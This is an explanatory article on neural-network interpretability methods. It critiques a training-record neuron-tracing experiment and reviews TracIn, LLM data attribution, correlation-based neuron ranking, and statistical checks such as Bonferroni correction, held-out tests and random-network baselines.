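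Weights with large changes were often in the same column of a weight matrix. The researchers treated each column as a neuron and pooled the passages for its weights. They then set the neuron's weights to zero and checked which next-word predictions changed.

They counted 200 neurons for each of the two matrices in an MLP block, or 1,200 in the whole model, although the blocks have only 600 hidden units in total. In PyTorch's usual layout, a column of the second matrix holds the weights leaving one hidden unit, but a column of the first holds the weights from one coordinate of the incoming vector to all 200 hidden units. Some of the post's "neurons" are therefore probably input coordinates.

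### What the ablations changed

The method flagged 46 neurons, and the researchers found at least some connection to specific words for 23 of them, or 1.9% of the 1,200. All 23 were in the last layer. In their notes, they call the connection clear for four neurons and somewhat clear for seven, and describe most of the others as light, partial or weak.

Their main example is neuron 96 of the third layer's second matrix, whose weights changed sharply on passages containing "war". To test it, they took every prediction where the model chose "war" either before or after the ablation. The prediction changed in 56% of these 232 cases. They did the same for other words and neurons:

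| Neuron | Word | Did the training record flag the word? | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "War" | war | Yes | 130 of 232 (56%) |
| "War" | film | No | 42 of 74 (57%) |
| "War" | brigade | No | 14 of 25 (56%) |
| "Season" | season | Yes | 18 of 130 (13.8%) |
| "Season" | game | Yes | 28 of 211 (13.3%) |
| "Season" | forces | No | 4 of 29 (13.8%) |
| "Number" | number | Yes | 18 of 24 (75%) |
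| "Number" | few | No | 17 of 19 (89%) |

The post labels the totals as counts of changed predictions, but its percentages correspond to whole numbers only if they are totals.

The ablation shows that neuron 96 drives some predictions, but the name "war neuron" suggests the wrong role. In all five examples in the post, the model predicted a placeholder for rare words when intact and "war" only after the ablation, so the neuron was keeping it from predicting "war". Both predictions were wrong in all five examples. In one, the next word was "ship".

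The percentages can also exaggerate a neuron's importance for rare words. If the model predicts a word only after the ablation, every case counts as a change and the rate is automatically 100%. This happened with "kakapo", a species of parrot, in all seven cases.

### How far the results support the method

The table also includes words that the training record did not flag, which serve as an informal control. For the "war" and "season" neurons, predictions of unflagged words changed about as often as predictions of flagged ones. For the "number" neuron, the researchers point out that the record did not flag several related words, including "few", "single" and "large". These results suggest that the neurons affect many words and that the record flagged some of them, but not that the flagged words are the ones each neuron affects most.

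Neuron 173, also in the third layer's second matrix, gives better evidence. Ablating it changed predictions involving 28 words, and the record had flagged 18 of them in advance. However, the method often flagged the same words for different neurons. It flagged "war" and "season" for at least three neurons each, including 173. The 18 matches could therefore partly reflect words that the selection rule tends to find for any neuron in the last layer.

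A control with random neurons would help settle this, but the post reports none. The researchers could have ablated unflagged neurons from the same layer and counted how many "war" predictions changed. In such a small model, removing almost any neuron from the last layer might affect some of those predictions.

The researchers also ran their ablation tests on the passages that caused each neuron's large changes. The flagged words were unusually common in those passages by design, so they had more chances to appear among the changed predictions. Tests on new text would avoid this problem.

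They argue that the record of training updates adds information missing from the finished model, because they could not find these neurons from activations alone. For the word "war", neuron 96 was not among the ten neurons in the third layer with the highest average values or the ten with the lowest. Some of these averages are as low as −13, so they are probably weighted sums from before the nonlinear function. But a neuron can influence a decision without having an extreme average, and the post does not compare the method with gradient times activation or with correlation between neurons and outputs. The experiment shows only that ranking neurons by average value missed these ones, and a better measurement on the finished model might have found them.

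The researchers found no connection between training text and what attention heads do. They list possible reasons, such as heads responding to relations between words, which a count of single words would miss. But they doubt that such reasons explain the failure, and expect that some analysis of the heads' weight changes could still work. Ablating parts of attention heads was not a useful test, because the model then usually predicted the same word everywhere. They also expect the method to miss features spread over many neurons, because each weight would change too little to be among the 1,000 largest changes.

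### 490 exabytes

For a model the size of GPT-3, the post assumes 175 billion weights and 700 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, divided into passages of 1,000 tokens. With four bytes per weight for each passage, the record would take up

$$175\times10^9\times\frac{700\times10^9}{1{,}000}\times 4\ \text{bytes}=4.9\times10^{20}\ \text{bytes},$$

or 490 exabytes. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes. The researchers consider this within reach of large databases such as Google's Spanner, and a small price if the records help to detect dangerous behaviour. This seems optimistic, since the record would be as large as 700 million copies of the model.

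They add that compression could make it much smaller. Their method uses only the largest changes, so the engineer could discard the rest during training. Keeping the largest 0.13% for each passage, at 12 bytes for a value and its position, would still take about 1.9 exabytes. Keeping 1,000 changes per passage would take only 8.4 terabytes, but these would cover only a tiny fraction of the weights, and no one has shown that they would be informative.

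### TracIn: using checkpoints instead

TracIn avoids the need for the full record by calculating gradients after training, from saved checkpoints. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to measure how much a training example $z$ affected the loss on another example $z'$, such as one whose prediction the engineer wants to explain.

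Like loss change allocation, TracIn multiplies the weights' movement by a gradient, here that of the loss on $z'$. A plain gradient descent step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ therefore lowers the loss on $z'$ by about $\eta\,\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z')$. Ideally, the engineer would add up this quantity over every step that used $z$. The practical version adds it up over $k$ checkpoints:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z;\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla L(z';\theta_{t_i}).$$

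Suppose a model has two neurons with one weight each. At one checkpoint, the loss gradients for these weights are −0.2 and 0.1 on a training example, and −0.3 and −0.1 on the prediction. The dot product is 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05, so a training step on that example with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the loss on the prediction by about 0.005. The first neuron contributes 0.006 to this reduction and the second −0.001. To study one neuron, an engineer could use only its weights and rank the training examples by how much they improved the prediction through that neuron.

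For the GPT-3-sized model, ten checkpoints would take up 7 terabytes, but the engineer would have to recalculate the gradients for all the training text at each one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) estimates that this takes six operations per weight and token, roughly the same as training on the text once. Ten checkpoints would therefore need about ten times the computation of the original training run. Searching fewer candidate examples would reduce this in proportion.

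### How accurate TracIn is

Garima and colleagues tested the approximation for single training steps on an MNIST classifier. Across 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978.

"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" also tests whether TracIn can find incorrect labels, after changing 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10. It ranks each training image by the image's influence on its own loss. A mislabelled image should rank high because the network has to learn the wrong label almost entirely from that image. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while two competing methods found less than half. This is good evidence that the scores can identify unusual examples, but the experiment did not test whether they explain individual decisions. It also used only the weights of the last layer, so it provides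 little evidence about neurons in other layers.

The scores depend on which checkpoints are used. On MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final one, where most gradients are tiny. In the CIFAR-10 test, using an early checkpoint exposed more mislabelled deer and frogs, while using a later one exposed more mislabelled trucks. Garima and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

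The formula assumes that training uses each example exactly once between checkpoints. A language model may process a passage only once during training, but TracIn gives that passage a contribution at every checkpoint, including those saved before the model had seen it. Garima and colleagues suggest reading the score as the influence the example would have had if training had used it at each checkpoint, which is meaningful but is not the influence it actually had.

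The optimizer also makes tracing difficult. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that ideal TracIn assumes plain gradient descent with one example per step, which is unrealistic. Language models usually train with AdamW, which carries over earlier gradients and rescales the update for each weight. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) analyzes methods like TracIn, finds that the largest error in how researchers set them up is a mismatch with the actual optimizer, and proposes a version for AdamW. The remaining error depends mainly on the learning rate and the length of training. The SERI MATS researchers avoided the optimizer problem by training with plain gradient descent, but AdamW's updates are harder to divide among the examples.

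TracIn can also overestimate the influence of examples with unusually large gradients, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes. Garima and colleagues found that misclassified training examples strongly influenced many unrelated predictions, so they removed these examples from their lists to see clearer patterns. The SERI MATS method probably has the same weakness, because it keeps only the largest weight changes, and passages the model predicts badly tend to cause large changes.

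### Data attribution in today's language models

Researchers can now trace outputs to training text in much larger models, mostly by compressing the gradients. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduces TrackStar, which stores a compressed gradient for each training passage and compares each one with a query's gradient. The researchers applied it to models with up to eight billion weights and searched all of English C4, a collection of 365 million passages of web text.

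Later methods use less storage. For a layer whose gradient is a $d_1$ by $d_2$ table of numbers, *LoRIF* (2026) stores an approximation with as few as $d_1+d_2$ numbers. A 64 by 64 table would shrink from 4,096 numbers to 128. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) keeps little more than the signs of 2,048 combined values for each part of the network. In a model with 32 billion weights, this takes about 115.6 kilobytes per example, compared with 62.4 gigabytes for the full gradient. Processing each example takes about a quarter of a second on one Nvidia B200 processor. At these rates, a collection with as many passages as C4 would need about 42 terabytes and 25,000 processor-hours.

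This compression combines the gradients of many weights into each stored value, so the engineer can still find influential passages but can no longer tell how much each neuron contributed. To learn that, they would have to recalculate the full gradients for the top passages, which is manageable for a few hundred.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) avoids calculating a gradient for every training example. Berdoz and colleagues start with a text that the model has generated. They train one copy of the model to make the text more likely and another to make it less likely, then look for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies. To test the method, they trained the original model for one step on the top passages and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed.

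On a small model trained on Wikipedia, the new method's top 20 passages changed the probability by 77% on average, compared with 10% for TrackStar's choices and 9% for random ones. But BM25, a keyword search that does not use the model, reached 68%, and did better than the new method when each could choose only one passage. For factual text, an engineer should therefore check whether an attribution method finds anything that a keyword search would miss. On a second model, trained on literary texts, the new method's advantage over keyword search was much larger. In a test on only four generated texts, Berdoz and colleagues also retrained that model without the new method's top passages, which raised the loss on those texts more than removing the passages chosen by the other methods.

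### Starting from a known component

The SERI MATS researchers used training data to look for interesting neurons. An engineer who already has a candidate neuron can do the reverse and look for the training examples that shaped it. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines data attribution for any behaviour that varies smoothly with the weights, so the behaviour could be a neuron's activation instead of the loss on an output.

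Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, do this for attention heads. They mainly study *induction heads*, which help a model continue a repeated pattern by finding an earlier copy of the current word and predicting the word that followed it. For a training example $z$, they calculate

$$I(z)=-\nabla L(z)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla f,$$

where $f$ measures how well the head does its job and both gradients cover only the head's own weights. The matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves as those weights change. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the loss curves steeply. Since $H$ is too large to calculate exactly, they use an approximation.

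They then retrained four models, with 14 to 160 million weights, on different data. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the formation of induction heads, and adding extra copies of them sped it up. Removing or copying the same number of random examples had little effect. A control of this kind, which the SERI MATS experiment lacks, makes the causal claim much stronger.

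Many of the influential passages contained repetitive text such as computer code, LaTeX and XML, which fits a component that continues repeated patterns. But examples chosen for one induction head also affected the others, so the method identified data for a type of behaviour more than for a particular head. The models ended with similar induction scores with or without the selected examples. The scores kept rising even when Chen and colleagues blocked learning from 95% of the examples while the heads were forming. The influential examples therefore mostly affected how quickly the heads formed, and no small set of examples was responsible for their existence.

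Chen and colleagues also describe how to apply the method to MLP neurons, but their retraining experiments cover only attention heads. They applied it to models with one and seven billion weights without retraining them, so the only evidence for those models is whether the selected passages look relevant. The score also leaves out indirect effects. An example can change an earlier layer, and through it a neuron's inputs and behavior, without changing the neuron's own weights. A score based only on those weights will miss that example.

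## Correlating each neuron with the output and the expected output

Correlation requires only the activations and outputs from running the trained network on many inputs. Gradient scores require a backward pass, and tracing them to training examples also requires copies of the network saved during training.

### The procedure

The answer has to vary across the chosen inputs. To study how the digit classifier recognizes "7", the engineer needs images of "7" and of other digits. They then choose whether to compare the activations with the expected output or with a number computed from the network's actual output.

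For $n$ inputs, let $a_i$ be a neuron's activation on input $i$, $y_i$ the chosen output variable, and $\bar a$ and $\bar y$ their averages. Pearson's correlation coefficient is

$$r=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n (a_i-\bar a)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

The numerator is positive if above-average activations tend to occur with above-average values of $y$. The denominator keeps $r$ between −1 and 1 and removes the scale, so a neuron with tiny activations can have the same $r$ as one with activations a thousand times larger.

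The engineer ranks the neurons by the absolute value of $r$, because a neuron that is reliably inactive on "7" is as informative as one that is reliably active. They record the sign for later use and recompute $r$ for the top neurons on inputs not used in the ranking.

Scoring every neuron needs only one forward pass per input, because the software just keeps running totals of $a$, $a^2$ and $ay$ for each neuron, along with totals of $y$ and $y^2$. If a neuron has the same activation on every input, the denominator is zero, so $r$ is undefined and the neuron is left out of the ranking.

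For a yes/no target, the engineer codes "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The formula then simplifies to the *point-biserial correlation*,

$$r=\frac{\bar a_1-\bar a_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where $\bar a_1$ and $\bar a_0$ are the average activations on the "yes" and "no" inputs, $s$ is the standard deviation over all inputs, and $p$ is the share of "yes" inputs. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) calculates this for 98,304 neurons of a language model, with original texts coded as 1 and AI-written texts as 0. It ranks the neurons by a related measure, *Cohen's d*, which divides the difference between the two averages by the typical spread within the groups.

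On a fixed set of inputs, $r$ and $d$ rank the neurons in the same order. But $r$ also depends on the share of "yes" inputs. A neuron with $d=2$ has an $r$ of 0.71 if half of the images show a "7", and 0.51 if a tenth of them do. Correlations are therefore not directly comparable between datasets with different shares of "yes" inputs.

### Expected output or actual output

Suppose the engineer asks whether each of four images shows a "7" and records one neuron:

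| Image | Activation | Expected output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The average activation is 0.5, so the deviations from it are −0.4, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The expected outputs deviate from their average by −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying each pair of deviations and adding the products gives 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.7. The denominator is the square root of 0.5 times the square root of 1, or 0.707, so $r$ is 0.99. Using the network's outputs instead of the expected outputs makes the two middle products negative, so the sum falls to 0.1 and $r$ to 0.14.

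The neuron almost perfectly separates the images that show a "7" from those that don't, but it correlates only weakly with the network's output. If this held on many more images, later layers would probably be making little use of the neuron, or other neurons would be outweighing it. A neuron with the opposite pattern, a high correlation with the network's output and a low one with the expected output, might be contributing to the network's mistakes.

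Such a large gap is possible only because this network is wrong half the time. If a classifier is right on 98% of images, and half of both the expected and the actual outputs are "yes", the two outputs have a correlation of 0.96. A neuron with an $r$ of 0.99 for the expected output must then have an $r$ of at least 0.91 for the actual one. To tell which of the two outputs a neuron follows in an accurate network, the engineer has to include many inputs that the network gets wrong.

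Another option is to correlate activations with the loss on each input, which depends on both the expected and the actual output. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, did this for the 1.8-billion-weight version of the language model Qwen 1.5, using multiple-choice arithmetic questions. They looked at the ten questions on which the neuron with the highest correlation had its lowest activations. All ten were multiplications where the last digit was enough to pick out the right answer. For example, 56,510 × 52,373 has to end in 0, so if only one of the listed choices does, it must be the answer. The neuron's activations also differed clearly between all the questions with this shortcut and those without it.

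This result is useful because nobody had labelled the shortcut in advance. However, it shows only that the neuron's activation distinguishes questions with the shortcut from those without it. Zhao and colleagues leave to future work whether the model uses the neuron to answer the questions that contain the shortcut.

### One activation per input

The formula needs one activation for each value of $y$. A neuron in the small digit classifier provides that, but a filter in an image network has an activation at every position in the picture, and a neuron in a transformer has one at every token.

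The simplest solution is to average over positions, as *On the importance of single directions for generalization* does for image filters. But averaging dilutes local responses. A filter with an activation of 3 at one of 100 positions and 0 elsewhere has the same average as a filter with an activation of 0.03 everywhere. Taking the maximum preserves the local response, but a single noisy position can then determine the value. In a language model, the engineer can also use only the activation at the last token before the answer, but this misses neurons that contributed to the answer at earlier tokens.

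Zhao and colleagues avoid the choice by adding the same 20 positions to every text. These positions hold a *soft prompt*, a series of vectors that they train to improve the model's answers while leaving its weights unchanged. The soft prompt comes after the question, so the model can gather information from the question at those positions. They calculate $r$ separately at each position and use the highest result as the neuron's value.

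The formula takes the maximum correlation across positions before the absolute value, so it underrates neurons with negative correlations. A neuron with an $r$ of −0.9 at one position and 0.05 at the others would score 0.05. Taking the absolute value first would fix this.

If the output variable also has a value at every token, such as the score of the correct next word, no pooling is necessary. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) calculates Pearson's $r$ over all tokens, although it compares neurons in two models rather than neurons and outputs. When a whole text has only one label, calculating $r$ over tokens makes the correlations look far more certain than they are. Copying the label to each of 500 tokens turns 100 texts into 50,000 data points, but there are still only 100 independent labels.

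### Fifty noisy copies of one image

A correlation over a dataset describes what a neuron does across many images. To explain the prediction for a single image, *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling* (Lengerich, Konam and colleagues, 2017) makes 50 copies of that image and multiplies every pixel in each copy by a random number drawn from a normal distribution centred on 1. It then ranks neurons by the absolute correlation between their activation and the network's output over the 50 copies.

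All the copies show the same thing, so the expected output is constant and a neuron can only be correlated with the actual output. Correlation over copies of one image can also give a different result from correlation over a dataset. A neuron that fires equally strongly on every "7" correlates well with the answer over a dataset, but it may barely change between copies of one "7". Another neuron may follow small changes in the output on this image but have no consistent relation to the answer on others.

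When the noise is small, this correlation has a simple interpretation. Let $u$ be the list of slopes that describe how the neuron's activation responds to the noise on each pixel, and $v$ the same list for the output. Then, approximately,

$$r\approx\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

A high value means the neuron and the output respond to the same pixels in similar proportions. The formula doesn't include the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron, so a neuron with no effect on the output can still score highly. The method also registers almost nothing in dark regions, because multiplying a black pixel by any number leaves it black.

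Lengerich and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16, a 16-layer image network that they trained to detect whether a picture contains people. For each of seven middle layers, they took the five highest-ranked neurons and traced each one back to a patch of the image. They compared the correlation ranking with several others, including *activation precision*, which ranks neurons higher if their activations vary little between the copies.

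Across five test images, 93% of the patches from the correlation ranking contained part of a person, compared with 96% for activation precision and 91 to 94% for four simpler rankings. With 35 patches per image, one percentage point is fewer than two patches, so most of these differences mean little. Lengerich and colleagues also trained a second, smaller network to recognize people from the patches alone. With five patches, its accuracy was 70.5% for correlation, 94% for activation precision, and 78.7% for a ranking by the variance of each neuron's outgoing weights, which does not depend on the image. With 20 patches, accuracy for correlation rose to 93.1%, but the weight-based ranking still did slightly better.

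The paper says the correlation approximates each neuron's influence on the output. Its experiments don't test this, because a patch can show a person even if the neuron that led to it has no effect on the answer. As evidence, it reports that the correlation and precision rankings selected increasingly similar neurons as training went on. But this agreement doesn't show that the neurons influence the output, which ablating them would test directly.

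### Rank correlation, selectivity and mutual information

Pearson's $r$ measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, and a few extreme values can dominate it. Suppose a neuron has activations of 1, 2, 3 and 20 on four images, and the output scores are 3, 2, 1 and 10. Pearson's $r$ is 0.96, although the score falls as the activation rises on the first three images. *Rank correlation* (Spearman's) replaces each value with its position in the order, so the activations become 1, 2, 3, 4 and the scores 3, 2, 1, 4, which gives a correlation of only 0.2. Activations often include a few extreme values, so it is worth calculating both correlations and examining the neurons for which they differ widely.

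The ten digit labels can't be sensibly placed on a single numerical scale, so the engineer can either calculate ten correlations, one for each digit against the rest, or use the *correlation ratio*, which is based on the share of a neuron's variance that lies between classes rather than within them. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) uses this ratio to find neurons that respond to particular languages, with 1,000 sentences in each of five languages. The ratio gives one number per neuron and doesn't distinguish unusually low activity on a language from unusually high activity.

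*Class selectivity* measures how far a neuron favours a single class. "On the importance of single directions for generalization" defines it as

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on its strongest class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all the others. For averages of 0.9 and 0.1, selectivity is 0.8. It ranges from 0 to 1 for neurons that are never negative, such as ReLU neurons. Unlike $r$, it ignores how much the activations vary within each class, so a neuron that fires strongly on a tenth of the sevens can look as selective as one that fires moderately on all of them. It also turned out to be a poor guide to which units the network needs.

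Other indices define selectivity differently. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) counts how many classes appear among the images that activate a neuron most. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) counts how often a neuron is active in each language and calculates the entropy of these frequencies, which is low when one or two languages account for most of the activity. A neuron that rarely fires could get a low entropy by chance, so the method first removes neurons with weak overall activity.

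*Mutual information* measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the answer, whatever the shape of the relation. Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the corresponding answers are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The answer is 1 exactly when the activation is 0.5, so the activation determines the answer and the mutual information is one bit, even though Pearson's $r$ is 0. Mutual information can also detect a neuron with low selectivity that carries a little information about every class.

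Mutual information is harder to estimate than correlation. The engineer usually has to sort the activations into bins, and with few inputs per bin, even an unrelated neuron appears informative. Mutual information also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a neuron is more active for "yes" or "no".

### Ranking neurons by a classifier's weights

All these measures consider one neuron at a time. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ranked neurons together, in translation and language models of a type that preceded transformers. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech, from all the activations at once. A neuron's rank for a given label depended on the absolute value of its weight in this classifier. (Their "neurons" are the coordinates of the models' internal vectors.)

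Without further constraints, the classifier would spread its weights over nearly every neuron. Dalvi and colleagues therefore used an *elastic net*, which adds two penalties to the loss:

$$\lambda_1\sum_j|\theta_j|+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2.$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the weight on neuron $j$. The first penalty drives many weights to zero. If two neurons are nearly identical, the first penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, while the second tends to split the weight between them.

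The ranking was tested by keeping 10% of the neurons and setting the rest to zero. For English parts of speech in a translation model, the classifier's accuracy was 93.5% with all neurons, 69.8% with only the top 10%, and 15.8% with only the bottom 10%, so the ranking identified the neurons that this classifier used. But when the classifier was retrained on each group, its accuracy was 89.1% with the top neurons and 80.6% with the bottom ones, so most of the information was available even in the neurons ranked last.

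A classifier's weights can differ greatly from each neuron's individual correlation with the answer. Suppose one neuron's activation is the answer plus some noise, and a second neuron's activation is the same noise. The second neuron has no correlation with the answer, but subtracting it from the first gives the answer exactly, so the classifier gives both neurons large weights. The weights also depend on scale, since a neuron with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect. The engineer should therefore divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before training the classifier.

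*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares the two methods on the task of telling AI-written text from human text. One selects neurons with a linear classifier that uses only the first penalty. The other tests each neuron separately, estimating the probability that its activation is higher on a random text of one kind than on a random text of the other, and keeps the neuron if that probability is above 0.7 or below 0.3. The two methods chose largely different neurons. For text from four of the AI models, the classifier selected 58 to 74 neurons and the separate tests selected 238 to 784, but the smaller sets did at least as well.

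The likely reason is redundancy. Testing neurons separately keeps every neuron that carries the same useful signal, though the classifier needs only one of them. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which detects false statements by language models, reports a similar result. Classifiers trained on its highest-ranked neurons did much better than those trained on its lowest-ranked ones, but random sets of neurons did better still on average, possibly because the top neurons largely duplicate each other and random sets carry more varied information.

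Dropping duplicate neurons makes sense when building a detector, but it could be a mistake when looking for the neurons behind a decision, because the network may use all of the copies.

### Sensitivity and correlation as probabilities

Szeliga (2025), in *Statistical Analysis for Mechanistic Explainability of Artificial Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, combines a measure of how a neuron responds to the input with one of how the output relates to the neuron. He calls them *sensitivity* and *correlation*, but neither is a gradient or Pearson's $r$. Both are probabilities for pairs of images:

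- Sensitivity is the probability that a neuron's activation differs by more than a threshold, given that the two images have different labels.
- Correlation is the probability that the network gives the two images different answers, given that the activation differs by more than the threshold.

Szeliga measured both on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using a network with ten convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. He averaged each filter's activations over the image and set the threshold to one standard deviation of the neuron's activations. In most layers, the average sensitivity was between 0.4 and 0.5. Correlation was between 0.90 and 0.95 once he excluded neurons that never fired. He had expected high correlations because of the causal relation between neurons and the output.

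But chance alone would produce nearly the same numbers. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so if the network gives each answer about equally often, two random images get different answers about 90% of the time, regardless of the neuron's activation. Two random draws from a normal distribution differ by more than one standard deviation about 48% of the time. A neuron unrelated to the image's class would therefore have a sensitivity near 0.48 and a correlation near 0.90.

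Szeliga concludes that this part of the method failed and suggests measuring the size of the changes instead of their probability. Subtracting the chance values would also help. His other analysis avoids this problem by testing whether a neuron's average activation on one class differs from its average on the rest. At the 5% level, a neuron unrelated to the classes would pass an average of 0.5 out of ten tests, while the averages for the convolutional layers were about five to nine.

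### Seven hundred neurons by chance

Suppose that none of the 14,336 neurons in one MLP block of Llama 3.1 8B has any relation to the answer, and an engineer tests each one on 100 inputs at the usual 5% significance level. By definition, an unrelated neuron passes 5% of the time, so the expected number of false findings is

$$14{,}336\times0.05\approx717.$$

With 100 inputs, a neuron needs an $r$ of only about 0.20 in either direction to pass. The highest correlation in the layer would typically be around 0.4, which would look like a real finding at the top of a ranking. Four inputs, as in the example above, are far too few. If the activations are normally distributed, about 1% of unrelated neurons, more than 140 in this block, would reach a correlation of 0.99 in either direction.

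*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) runs 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights and correlates the model's activations with whether each review is positive. It uses combinations of neurons (principal components) rather than single ones. Several of the correlations are significant at the 5% level, although the model is untrained. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests.

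The simplest remedy is to use more inputs. With 1,000 inputs, about 717 unrelated neurons would still pass at the 5% level, but the highest correlation arising by chance would be only about 0.13. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the ten highest-ranked neurons had correlations of at least 0.43, which would be close to the chance maximum with 100 inputs but far above it with 1,000. They also used the best of 20 positions for each neuron, which raises the chance maximum further because each position is another opportunity for a chance correlation.

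The engineer can also make the test stricter with the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests to limit the probability of even one false finding. For 14,336 neurons, the 5% level becomes about 0.0000035, and with 100 inputs $r$ has to reach roughly 0.45. "Atomic Literary Styling" uses a level of 0.001 divided by 98,304, or about one in a hundred million. Such a strict level removes nearly all chance findings, but it also removes many neurons with a real, moderate correlation.

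A few false entries do little harm in a shortlist that will go on to ablation. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure instead controls the expected share of false findings, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains. The engineer sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and keeps the first $k$ neurons. If 200 neurons pass, about ten or fewer should be false.

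Both corrections rely on accurate p-values, but the standard formula for the p-value of $r$ can be wrong when activations have long tails. To avoid the formula, the engineer can randomly reassign the answers to the inputs, recalculate $r$ for every neuron, and record the highest absolute value. After 1,000 shuffles, they keep only the neurons whose original $|r|$ is above 95% of these maximums. The activations stay the same, so the network doesn't have to run again. If the engineer also takes the best of 20 positions in each shuffle, the threshold accounts for the choice of position too.

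*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) ranks neurons with an elastic net classifier, retrains it on random resamples of the data, and keeps only the neurons selected in more than 60% of the resamples. When there was no real relationship to find, no neuron met this threshold.

### New inputs and random networks

A further check is to test the selected neurons on held-out inputs. *Truth Neurons* (2025) selects neurons on one half of its data and tests them statistically on the other, because testing neurons on the data used to select them exaggerates their correlations. Of 717 chance findings, about 36 would pass again on new inputs, and only about 18 would also have the same sign as before.

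In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) show how much it can matter to test a neuron's label on new images. They studied 64 neurons in a network that classifies photographs of scenes. For each neuron, an automated system proposed a label to distinguish images that activated the neuron strongly from images that activated it weakly or not at all. All the labels fit the original images almost perfectly. The researchers then searched Google Images for each label and counted it as confirmed if at least 80% of the new images activated the neuron strongly.

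Only 20 labels passed. The label "plank, casserole" had fit 99.8% of the original images, but fewer than 4% of the new ones activated its neuron strongly. Even a confirmed label could be misleading. The neuron for "central reservation" responded strongly to 96% of the new images for that label, but also to 85% of the images for other labels. Similarly, a neuron that responds strongly to "yes" cases may also respond strongly to "no" cases, so the held-out inputs need to include both.

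Some correlations pass all these checks but have nothing to do with what the network learned. Images of "1" have fewer bright pixels than images of other digits, so a neuron whose random weights mostly add up brightness will tend to have a low activation on "1". This correlation will appear again on new images. To detect such cases, "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" recommends repeating the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights. Twenty copies are enough for a test at the 5% level. If the trained network's highest correlations are no higher than those in the random copies, they may reflect only the images and the network's architecture.

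## Checking whether a correlated neuron drives the decision

If a correlation holds on new inputs and is missing from random copies of the network, it is probably not a chance finding. But the neuron may still have no effect on the output. Conversely, a network can depend heavily on a neuron whose correlation with the answer is zero. Four simple cases show how this can happen:

| Neuron | Correlation with the answer | Effect of ablating it alone |
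|---|---|---|
| Copies the answer but has no outgoing weights | High | None |
| Cancels noise in another neuron | About zero | Large |
| Has duplicates | High | Small or none |
| Shares a cause with the answer | High | None on this answer |

### How correlation and effect come apart

Trained networks rarely contain a neuron whose outgoing weights are all exactly zero, but a neuron with very small outgoing weights has almost no effect on the decision.

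A neuron that cancels noise is called a *suppressor*. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two channels of a brain recording. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the experimental condition, and the second has a correlation of only 0.04. The best linear classifier still gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, because this removes noise that the channels share. The combination has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition.

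Haufe and colleagues warned neuroscientists that a large classifier weight doesn't mean a brain region carries the signal. An engineer looking for the neurons behind a decision could make the opposite mistake and dismiss a neuron that matters because its correlation with the output is low. If the two channels were neurons and the next layer used the same weights, the network would be wrong on about 1% of inputs. Fixing the second neuron at its average would raise this to about 7%, even though that neuron would rank last by correlation.

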